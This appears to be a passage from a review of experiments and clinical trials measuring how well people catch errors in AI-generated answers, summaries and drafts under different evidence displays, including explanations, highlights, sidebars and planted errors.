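Most of the experiments with links compared answers with and without sources, or recorded who opened a source. Four others gave every participant some evidence and varied how the screen presented it. They tested passages and AI explanations against a whole article, a sidebar against less visible lists of sources, coloured highlights against plain text, and claim-by-claim evidence against ordinary citations. Only two of the four measured whether people caught wrong answers.

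### The whole article, passages or an explanation

The CSIRO experiment by Irons and colleagues had 162 participants in three groups of 54. Each participant worked on a single screen, where a table listed five AI-generated answers about an article: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. A button next to each answer opened a side panel, which showed one group the whole article, another group three passages and the third group an AI explanation. Participants marked each answer with a tick or a cross and rated how sure they were. They did this for three articles, so each judged 15 answers.

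The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers also asked it for "plausible but incorrect" ones. Some were easy to catch, such as one that gave Alberta, Canada, as the location for an article about the capercaillie, a bird, in Scotland. Others required a closer look, such as one that gave a 35 per cent rise in breeding success when the same article reported that feeding the bird's predators had raised the number of chicks per hen by 130 per cent.

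| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Reported workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated usefulness of the evidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Error detection rate (arithmetic) | 73.7% | 80.7% | 40.5% |
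| False rejection rate (arithmetic) | 9.1% | 15.9% | 1.9% |

The two rates marked as arithmetic follow from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance. Let d be the error detection rate and r the false rejection rate. With 30 per cent of the answers wrong,

accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × d

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × (1 − d)

Subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes r and leaves d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, d is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or 0.405. The rates again depend on the assumption that exactly 30 per cent of the answers each group saw were wrong.

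Passages cut the time per correct judgement by 28 per cent compared with the whole article, and people found the work easier. Explanations cut it by 45 per cent, but people given them missed about six in ten wrong answers. The researchers found that the explanation group was much less accurate on wrong answers than each of the other groups. They report no such difference between passages and the whole article, so the seven-point gap in accuracy between those two may be chance.

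Participants did not notice the problem. Those who saw explanations rated their evidence as more useful than those who saw the whole article did. A company that chose a display by asking its users would probably choose the explanation.

The times in the table cover correct judgements only. By the same arithmetic, about 85 per cent of the explanation group's correct judgements were acceptances of right answers, compared with 71 per cent of the passage group's. If people accept answers faster than they reject them, part of the explanation group's lead in speed comes from this difference rather than from quicker reading.

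### Why the explanation misled people

The instructions may have made matters worse by making the explanations sound like a second opinion. They told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but this model had been instructed to justify every answer and only sometimes refused.

The group's results look much like those of people who simply followed the explanation, accepting nearly every right answer and rejecting a wrong one only when the explanation contradicted it. It is a guess that the participants did this, since the researchers do not report separate results for the wrong answers that the model refused to defend. If the guess is correct, the detection rate of 40.5 per cent reflects how often the model disagreed with wrong answers as much as the participants' vigilance, and a model with freer instructions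 might produce a higher rate.

Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give evidence without recommending a decision, or that set out the case for and against. They cite fact-checking research in which two-sided explanations reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it.

The results also suggest how the problem could reinforce itself. People who accept more answers may conclude that the AI is accurate, trust it more, and then check the next answer less critically. The experiment can't confirm this, because participants rated their trust only once, at the end.

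### People who look at the evidence

The detection rates describe reviewers who opened the evidence. The researchers discarded a participant's work on an article if the person never opened the PDF, opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers, or finished in under 30 seconds. They also replaced anyone who lost two or more articles for these reasons.

This makes the comparison between displays cleaner, but it leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants with links never opened one. If a reviewer catches 81 per cent of wrong answers when reading the passages, but opens them for only half of the answers and accepts the rest, the error detection rate falls to about 40 per cent, no better than with explanations. An always-open panel might avoid some of this loss, but participants here had to click a button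 to see anything.

### Counting the rework

Rework can use up the time that faster judgements save. The figures in the next table are calculated by applying the derived rates to a hypothetical 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. They assume that a missed error takes an hour to correct, as in the earlier cost-benefit examples, and that looking up a rejected answer again takes five minutes, whether or not the answer was wrong.

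| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 50) | 37 | 40 | 20 |
| Right answers rejected (of 950) | 87 | 151 | 18 |
| Judging the answers | 13 hours | 9 hours | 7 hours |
| Looking up the rejected answers | 10 hours | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| Putting missed errors right | 13 hours | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Total | 36 hours | 35 hours | 40 hours |

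On these assumptions, showing passages instead of the whole article saves about four hours of judging but adds about six hours of looking things up. Passages still do slightly better overall, but only because reviewers miss fewer errors with them, and that difference may be chance. The result depends heavily on the assumption that looking up a rejected answer takes five minutes. If the passage linked to the right place in the full document and a lookup took one minute, passages would take about 12 hours and the whole article about 15, before counting missed errors.

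Counting both review time and time lost to missed errors, showing explanations takes the least time if each missed error wastes less than about 44 minutes. Reviewers miss more errors with explanations, but the time they save on judging answers and looking things up makes up for it. Above 44 minutes, showing passages takes less time than showing explanations. An office could reasonably prefer explanations for checking draft meeting notes. A missed error in a drug dose is far more serious, and its harm can't sensibly be measured in minutes.

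### Answers that combine several parts of a text

Irons and colleagues split the results into short, simple answers (the location and the technology) and synthesised ones (the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions). They did this because one sentence in the article can establish a location, while a list of threats may draw on five paragraphs.

For simple answers, the display made no measurable difference to accuracy. For synthesised answers, people shown the whole article were more accurate than people shown explanations. They were also more accurate than people shown passages, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). Confidence was lower for synthesised answers, but the researchers found no sign that the drop depended on the display.

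People shown explanations accepted more synthesised answers than people shown the whole article, while people shown passages accepted fewer. If an answer lists three threats and the passages mention two, the third could be invented or could be elsewhere in the article, which the passage group couldn't see. The researchers speculate that people in this position preferred to reject the answer.

These results are weaker than the main ones because the analysis was exploratory and needs a new experiment to confirm it. They matter because much professional material, such as a discharge summary or a note on a contract, consists mostly of statements that each draw on several places in the source. The researchers say that directing people to the whole document may give higher accuracy for these more complex checks.

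### Where the sources sit on the screen

The CSIRO experiment varied the contents of the side panel but not its position. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) varied the position. In that study, 372 American adults wrote a short argumentative essay with help from a chatbot that searched the web. The topics were universal health care, rules for social media, and editing the genes of human embryos, eggs or sperm. Participants had to exchange at least four messages with the chatbot and cite at least four different sources.

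The chatbot's answers contained numbered citations, and each source had a card with its title, website and a snippet of text. The four versions of the screen differed in where the cards appeared:

- In the collapsible list, the cards stayed hidden until the participant pressed a button above the answer.
- With hover cards, a card popped up when the mouse moved over a citation.
- In the footer, all the cards appeared below the answer, like a bibliography.
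- In the aligned sidebar, the cards stayed visible beside the answer, each level with its citation.

The sidebar is the closest of these to a single-screen display, although it showed snippets instead of full documents. Keeping the cards level is harder than it sounds, because several citations can fall on one line. The software chooses the position y of each card to minimise the sum of

w × (y − t)²

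where t is the height of the citation on the page and w is a weight, under the condition that no two cards overlap. As the reader scrolls, cards near the middle of the screen get more weight, so they stay closest to their sentences.

| Display | Cards visible without any action | Cards next to the citation | Hovers over citations and cards | Seconds reading opened sources | Next action after writing was to look at a source |
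|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | No | No | 24 | 69 | 32% |
| Hover card | No | Yes | 23 | 23 | 39% |
| Footer | Yes | No | 36 | 41 | 42% |
| Aligned sidebar | Yes | Yes | 41 | 52 | 52% |

People with the sidebar went back to the sources most often while they were writing. People with hover cards tended to check a source, cite it and continue writing. The footer worked well at first, but its users cited fewer sources in later rounds, which He and Liu attribute to the effort of scrolling back to cards under earlier answers.

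Surprisingly, people read the most with the display that hid the sources best. The researchers suggest that people who choose to open a list may feel committed to reading it. But the software recorded only mouse and keyboard activity, so it missed any reading of sidebar cards that people didn't touch. The hover counts, by contrast, can overstate attention, since a mouse can cross a visible card on its way to something else. Reading times also varied enormously between people. Participants in every group cited about five and a half sources, so the displays changed how people looked at sources more than how many they used.

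The position of the cards had no significant effect on trust, on how transparent the chatbot seemed, or on people's confidence in their essays. He and Liu call this a "design safety zone", in which designers can add friction without losing users' trust. That claim is probably too strong, because a result that isn't significant doesn't establish that there was no effect, and stable trust is good only if the trust was about right to begin with. When there were few sources, people found them less useful in the sidebar than in the collapsible list.

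### More citations, better essays?

He and Liu then used a language model to score each essay on six skills, such as combining several sources, judging the strength of evidence and dealing with counterarguments. With few citations on the screen, the sidebar group scored lower than the group with the collapsible list. As the number of citations grew, the sidebar group's scores rose, while the other groups' scores stayed flat or fell.

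For combining sources, the published coefficients put the sidebar group 1.53 points behind on the model's scale when the chatbot showed no citations, and each citation narrowed the gap by 0.07. The group would therefore catch up at about 22 citations (1.53 / 0.07). Participants saw 26 on average over the whole conversation, so a typical essay written with the sidebar would come out slightly ahead. For the rated usefulness of the sources, the same calculation gives about 35 citations, more than most people saw.

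The researchers think the sidebar acts as an external memory, so people don't have to keep track of many sources in their heads. The poor start may be because the sidebar splits people's attention when there are too few sources to justify a second column. Both ideas are plausible, but the study can't test them properly because it didn't assign participants to see many or few citations. The number depended on what the chatbot wrote and how long people kept asking, and someone who asks eight questions may be a more careful writer anyway.

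A bigger gap for reviewers is that He and Liu did not check whether the chatbot's statements were right, so their results can't show whether any of the four displays would help people catch an error. An essay can combine its sources very well and still repeat a false statement from the chatbot. Participants also needed four sources to cite, which gave them a reason to look at sources even if they didn't doubt the chatbot.

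### Highlights that match the answer to its evidence

An experiment in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) measured error detection directly. HoT stands for highlighted chain of thought, and a chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. With HoT, the model first repeats the question with tags around the important facts, then writes its working with the same tags around the places where it uses those facts. The software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can follow a fact from the question to the step that depends on it.

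One test question asks how many pairs of lions a field will hold after 13 months if it starts with one "permanently infertile" pair. A small model trained to write ordinary working without highlights overlooked those two words and calculated 8,192 pairs. When trained on highlighted examples, the same model highlighted the words, wrote that the lions could not reproduce, and answered one. The colours mark matching facts and do not indicate how sure the model is.

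The researchers tested the highlights on 63 students, using 60 right and 60 wrong answers to arithmetic problems and to questions about a passage. They made a second copy of each answer with the colours removed. Each student judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, and had up to two minutes for each.

| | Plain text | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
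| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights cut the time people took by nearly a quarter. People also became better at recognising right answers (the false rejection rate fell from 21 to 16 per cent) but worse at recognising wrong ones (the error detection rate fell by 17 points). The wording was identical, so the difference must come from the colours, unless it is chance.

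It is reasonable to worry that these results are due to chance, because the researchers report no significance test and each person judged only about five wrong answers. A rough calculation from the published spread of the scores, assuming two groups of about equal size, puts the drop in error detection between 4 and 30 points. By the same method, the gain on right answers is small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for the drop in error detection than for the gain on right answers, though neither figure is precise.

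### Fewer errors, but more of them missed

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so reviewers with highlights could still make more correct judgements overall. Their figures imply that this would be true if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, reviewers with highlights would judge about 83 per cent of the 1,000 correctly, compared with 78 per cent without highlights, but they would accept 23 of the wrong answers instead of 14.

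The technique also makes the model more accurate. Across four sets of arithmetic problems and five models, average accuracy rose from about 87.5 to 90.2 per cent. In 1,000 answers, that would reduce the number of errors from about 125 to 98. If people then missed errors at the rates in the table, the number they missed would rise from about 35 to 44, even though the model made fewer. These totals are only indicative, because they combine results from different sets of questions.

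Matching colours show that the working uses a fact, but not that it uses the fact correctly. For example, a solution can highlight the right price and quantity and then add them when it should multiply. A reader who sees a match for every coloured fact may feel that the checking is done. The researchers warn that the structured format may create a false sense of reliability, which could have serious consequences in medicine, law and finance.

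The highlights in this experiment marked facts in the question itself, so checking the arithmetic problems was quite unlike checking an answer against a source. The questions about a passage come closer, because the passage served as the evidence, but the researchers don't report those results separately. The model also chose its own highlights. In earlier research that they cite, well-chosen highlights sped up decisions and poor ones made people less accurate, so highlights chosen by a different program might have a different effect.

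### Evidence claim by claim

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail, their interface that marks unsupported and omitted claims, with 26 NASA scientists and engineers. The participants edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism from reviewers. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other.

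Both were single-screen displays. In the simpler one, clicking a highlighted sentence showed the source's exact words in a panel on the right. PaperTrail used the same panel to list claims from the papers, with teal for claims the chatbot's answer included and red for those it left out. A bar at the top showed the share of relevant claims the answer covered.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
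|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft kept (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Reported workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Rated usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant.

The researchers measured how much people kept with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They counted whole words, ignored common ones such as "the", and treated different forms of a word as the same. They kept "not", because it can reverse a sentence. The score is

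1 − (number of edits / number of words in the longer text)

If the draft reads "The base supports 50 people" and the participant changes 50 to 36, the counted words are "base", "support", "50" and "people". One of the four has changed, so the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In a whole draft with perhaps 180 counted words, the same correction would give a score of 0.99.

The score also doesn't count checking that leads to no edits. One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot several questions to check its accuracy, and still received a score of 1, which stands for complete reliance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose the measure to find out whether people physically changed the text. It does show that, but it cannot show whether PaperTrail helped them find mistakes.

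### Clutter, delay and doubt

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several reasons why lower trust did not lead to more editing. Learning the interface may have taken attention away from the draft. It put three panels side by side, with further windows inside them, and one participant with a small laptop could read "only a line or two at a time". The system also took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, so four of them would use up six of the 20 minutes the researchers recommended for each task, although ready-made questions had instant answers. More than half of the participants mentioned the shortage of time, and one reported depending on the AI more because of it.

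Participants may also have reacted to PaperTrail in two different ways, which the averages would not show. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the AI more tended to keep more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation almost disappeared (0.06). The researchers think the extra checking features may have reassured some participants, while others became wary after seeing the AI's errors. The study had only 26 participants, so this explanation is tentative.

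PaperTrail's method of extracting claims was imperfect. When tested against existing collections, it recovered 88 per cent of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts, but only 62 per cent of those in a second collection, which a model had written. The researchers attribute part of the second result to errors in that collection, but the red list of omissions may still have been incomplete.

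Most participants still wanted something like this. They asked for help tracing a claim to its original context and complained about how much effort the screen took, which suggests that it showed too much at once. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose showing a simple source link or the coverage bar first, and opening the detailed claims only for complex or disputed questions.

### Time saved and errors missed

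| Change to the display | Time per answer | Error detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages instead of the whole article | Down 28% | 73.7% to 80.7%, possibly chance | 9.1% to 15.9% |
| AI explanation instead of the whole article | Down 45% | 73.7% to 40.5% | 9.1% to 1.9% |
| Highlights added to the answer | Down 24% | 72.2% to 54.8% | 21.2% to 15.5%, possibly chance |
| Aligned sidebar instead of a collapsible list | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
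| PaperTrail instead of ordinary citations | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Passages, explanations and highlights all made people faster. People shown passages spent less time searching and were at least as willing to reject an answer, sometimes too willing, so there is no sign that they saved time by checking less carefully. People shown explanations or highlights accepted more wrong answers, as one would expect if they were checking less. This is an inference, because nobody tracked what the participants read.

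The difference between passages and explanations fits the aviation research that separates help with finding information from help with deciding. Highlights fall somewhere between the two, but in Nguyen's experiment the model that wrote the answer also highlighted the facts that supported it.

Outside the CSIRO experiment, people's trust and behavior did not change together. The sidebar changed how people used the sources, but their trust did not measurably change. PaperTrail reduced trust without changing how much people edited.

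None of the four experiments tested the basic claim for a single-screen display, that people catch more errors when the source is beside the answer than when it is in another window. The CSIRO researchers put all their evidence in the same panel. Nguyen showed both the highlighted and the plain answers on the same page as the question, and both NASA interfaces had a source panel. The experiment by He and Liu did vary how close the sources were, but it included no planted errors for people to find.

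The experiments also did little to test whether people notice what an answer leaves out. Participants in the CSIRO and highlighting experiments decided whether an answer was correct, not whether it was complete. PaperTrail listed missing claims, but the researchers did not count how many of those claims people added to the draft.

The tasks were also short, and the material was unfamiliar. Participants judged 10 or 15 answers, or edited two drafts. Even the study of NASA researchers excluded anyone who knew the papers well, whereas a physician reviewing a summary may have treated the patient for years.

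## Trials with clinicians

Clinicians know much more about their material than most participants in those experiments did, so they might catch errors that other people miss. Researchers have had them work with AI answers, summaries and drafts, and recorded their decisions, how long they took or the errors they let through. The cases were exam questions, simulated patients or past records, so no patient's care depended on the outcome.

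### Dermatology questions with cited answers

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians who assess skin conditions and gave them 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. They took each question in three steps:

1. They chose an answer without help.
2. They saw the answer from CORA, a RAG system for dermatology, along with the passages it cited (five at most), and marked each passage as supporting the answer or not.
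3. They kept their first answer or changed it.

The passages came from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the titles so that physicians would judge the text rather than its reputation. The model that chose the highlights was not shown CORA's answer, so it could not select sentences to support that answer. Physicians had to rate every passage before moving on, whereas many people in the online experiments never opened a source. This study therefore comes closer to testing what happens when people look at the evidence.

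The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent before they saw CORA's answer to 82.6 per cent afterwards. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. Some of the gain may have come from thinking again, which the study could not rule out because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The test was also easier for CORA than clinical use would be, because the researchers chose only from questions for which the system rated the evidence it found as sufficient. These made up less than half of the original set.

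### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

A physician can use AI advice well by accepting it when it is right or resisting it when it is wrong. An accuracy score combines the two, but Chanda and colleagues separated them using two measures from earlier research.

Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the physician switched to the AI's answer / all such cases

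Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong:

relative self-reliance = cases in which the physician kept the first answer / all such cases

Ideally, both measures would be 100 per cent. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Self-reliance is narrower than the error detection rate because it counts only wrong AI answers to questions that the physician had first answered correctly.

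| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When CORA's answer was wrong, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported CORA, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought nothing did. The overall figures, which suggest that physicians were fairly discriminating, don't show this difference.

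Following the supported advice was still a good bet. In the 144 cases where exactly one of them was right and the physician saw support, CORA was the one that was right 84 per cent of the time. Even with no support, it was right in 50 of 75 cases, or 67 per cent. Physicians lost 61 chances to correct themselves by not adopting right advice, and made 17 new errors by adopting wrong advice. (The other six of the 23 reversals must have come when CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, so they may have been slips.)

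Chanda and colleagues regard abandoning a right answer as the more dangerous kind of error. A wrong treatment harms a patient equally however the physician arrived at it, but when a physician abandons a right answer because of the tool, the tool has introduced the error, and a hospital buying it would want to know about such errors.

CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. These included 473 of the 521 cases that the physicians first answered correctly, and 171 that only CORA got right. A physician who accepted every CORA answer would therefore have scored about five percentage points more than these physicians did using their judgement. They finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right.

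Sánchez describes a similar gap in a randomised trial of 50 physicians working through complex written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

### Whether the citations caused the deference

The physicians themselves judged which answers had supporting citations, after seeing both the question and CORA's answer. Because the researchers did not decide which answers would have them, the results in the table can't establish that a convincing citation makes physicians give in to wrong advice.

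A physician who had already accepted CORA's answer might read an ambiguous passage as support for it, in which case the change of mind would have caused the rating rather than the reverse. The researchers tried to prevent this by repeating an instruction above every passage to rate support separately from whether the answer was right, but people may not be able to separate the two judgments. Uncertainty could also explain both the rating and the change of mind, since a physician who guessed at first would probably be more easily convinced by a passage and more willing to switch.

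The numbers are also small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 8 of 23 runs from 17 to 53 per cent. The 23 cases may come from fewer than 23 questions, because up to three physicians rated each question, and a single misleading passage could account for several of the cases. The published intervals allow for repeated decisions by the same physician but not for repeated questions, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

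Chanda and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that a source could not truly have supported an incorrect answer. A textbook can state a general rule that does not apply to the patient in the question, or give advice that has since changed. A physician who marked such a passage as supportive would have read it correctly. The study doesn't separate these passages from those that only shared a topic with the answer, which physicians could have caught by reading more closely.

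Physicians had some reason to trust supported answers. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when a majority judged that at least one passage supported the answer, and 65.8 per cent otherwise. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no such relationship in Google's health answers. The difference is probably due in part to CORA's instructions to answer only from the passages it retrieved. Raters who knew the field and had seen CORA's answer may also have judged passages more generously when they believed the answer.

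### Reviewing a draft or writing from scratch

Unlike an exam answer, a hospital discharge summary contains dozens of statements, so reviewing an AI draft may not be quicker than writing the summary. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, tested this at Kyoto University Hospital in February and March 2025. They randomised 21 eye doctors and trainees either to edit AI drafts or to write from scratch with the same templates. Four withdrew for lack of time before they knew which group they were in, leaving eight editors and nine writers.

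Each participant wrote a discharge summary and then a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. The AI tool, CocktailAI, used a small Google model to extract facts from the record and put them into a template. Specialists who did not know who had written what then scored the documents and the unedited drafts from 0 to 10.

| | Discharge summary | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of the AI draft on time | 59 seconds faster | 53 seconds slower |
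| 95% confidence interval | 151 seconds faster to 32 slower | 7 seconds faster to 113 slower |
| Quality, written from scratch | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Quality, AI draft edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Quality, AI draft unedited | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Neither difference in time was statistically significant. Taken at face value, they nearly cancel out, so a physician who used drafts for both documents would save about six seconds per patient. Both differences were significant in a secondary analysis, but that result depended on treating each document as independent evidence, although the documents came from only 17 people.

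Takayama and colleagues think referrals took longer because they vary more in style, so physicians had to rework a rigid template. The order of the tasks could also explain the delay, since all the participants had just summarized the same patient before they reached the referral. Those writing from scratch already knew the facts and could finish in under three minutes. The others had the extra work of reading and checking a second draft when they could have written the letter from memory.

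Editing improved the drafts by nearly two points for summaries and nearly three for referrals. The edited drafts also scored higher than documents written from scratch, though in the main analysis only the difference for referrals was statistically significant. Only one specialist scored each patient's documents, so it is not known whether another would have agreed. The specialists could also often tell the documents apart. They correctly identified 76 per cent of the summaries written from scratch and 60 per cent of the edited ones, compared with about a third expected from guessing among three kinds.

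The scores covered invented content and possible harm, but Takayama and colleagues did not count the errors in the drafts or how many remained after editing. A physician could raise a draft's score by improving its wording while leaving a wrong dose in place.

### Answering questions from a linked summary

In the heart-failure study by Verma and colleagues, physicians could decide when to open the record, which is closer to how a source display is ordinarily used. Each physician reviewed the same eight patients, with a summary for some and the record alone for others.

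Practice affected physicians' speed much more than the summary did. They took 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.6 on their last, while the summary saved less than a minute on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 86.7 per cent with the summary available and 88.1 per cent without it, getting two or three of the 19 questions about each patient wrong in both cases.

When the clinicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5 per cent of the questions. The share was 83 per cent for questions about dry weight, 52 per cent for those about the dose of a diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid), and 28 per cent for those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors (a common type of heart drug). Their answers were about as accurate when they came from the summary (88.0 per cent) as from the record (86.4 per cent).

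Relying on the summary did not noticeably hurt, which is mildly reassuring. But the physicians chose which questions to answer from it, and they may have gone to the record precisely when the summary looked doubtful or incomplete. Some did notice inaccuracies or missing information, which made them trust the summaries less. The results also do not show how the physicians would have done with a worse summary. If the dry weight of 80 kilograms in a summary had been out of date, the four in five who took it straight from the summary would probably have repeated the error.

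Heavier use of the summary was associated with faster completion (a correlation of −0.62 between use and time), but the same self-selection affects this result. The summary may have saved physicians time, or patients with simpler histories may have been quicker to deal with and easier to summarise.

### An invented splint

A study at an emergency department in Seoul reported a clearer reduction in time. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past patients. After an hour's break, they did the same 50 cases in a different order by editing AI drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

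Everyone wrote by hand first, and the hour's break probably wasn't long enough for physicians to forget the cases. Some of the saving may therefore come from having already written a note about the same patient, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of the draft. The Kyoto trial avoided this problem by assigning each person to only one method, and it found no clear saving.

Three other emergency physicians scored the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind they were reading.

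| | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The assessors saw each draft six times, once for every physician who edited it, which may have influenced them. When Song and colleagues counted only the scores from the first viewing, the edited drafts still scored higher for conciseness, but the other differences were no longer significant.

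The physicians in Seoul had much less to improve than those in Kyoto. The Seoul model was also small, but its developers had trained it on the emergency department's own discharge cases, so its drafts already looked like what the physicians would write. As drafts get better, review improves their average quality less, and its value depends almost entirely on catching the few serious errors that remain.

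The researchers looked for such errors in the 50 drafts and found one invention and six omissions. The invention was a record of a splint and a dressing that were never applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

This is a detection rate of 83 per cent, but for a single error. Even if those six were typical of emergency physicians, the 95 per cent confidence interval for detecting that error would run from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent. They had also written a note on the same patient earlier that day without mentioning a splint, so the invented procedure may have stood out more than it would have to someone who read the draft first.

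Song and colleagues compared the AI's omissions with the notes that physicians had written by hand. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the physician had left out the same item, which the researchers take as a sign that the missing facts were minor. That is plausible, although physicians can also habitually leave out important facts. The researchers did not check whether physicians restored the missing items when editing the drafts, so the audit provides little evidence of how well reviewers notice omissions.

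### Planted errors in replies to patients

A better way to measure how often reviewers miss errors is to plant several and check whether reviewers catch each one. Biro and colleagues did this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

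On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6 per cent of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician dealt with all four. At that rate, if 50 of 1,000 drafts were faulty, about 33 faulty replies would reach patients.

Some of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. If seven to nine sent a given draft unedited, at least four others edited it without dealing adequately with the error. A clinic that treated edits as proof of review would have counted those replies as properly checked.

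In a survey, 90 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 80 per cent that they reduced cognitive workload, and 75 per cent that they were safe to use.

The study had no group that wrote replies unaided, so it can't show that the drafts made care worse. A busy doctor might well leave out the same warning without AI. But in this simulation, physicians had to approve every reply, and most of the faulty ones still got through.

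The contrast with Seoul, where five of six physicians removed the invented splint, probably has more to do with the errors and the setting than with the doctors. The Seoul physicians had already studied the case, and the invented procedure was there in the text for them to notice. A missing warning is harder to notice because the reply can look normal without it.

### Whether expertise protects

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists follow wrong advice. Sánchez considers it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

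| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists rejected the AI's wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still misread over half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. As Sánchez points out, the AI was fictional, real systems err much less often, and no patient was at risk, so the figures are not estimates of how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions in a screening clinic.

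*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* suggests that experience may protect readers from being misled by AI. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called 63 per cent of the falsely marked scans normal without the AI and 23 per cent with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 per cent, while very experienced readers called 63 per cent normal both times. However, each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, and each group apparently had three readers, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible reader could change the pattern.

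Experts can also miss things because the software did not flag them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. Clinicians could similarly miss a diagnosis that a summary omits, if they take the omission to mean that there is nothing to find.

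There is little sign that knowing about AI is enough by itself to catch a model's errors. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six written cases. Half of them received advice from a language model, with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all the physicians had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

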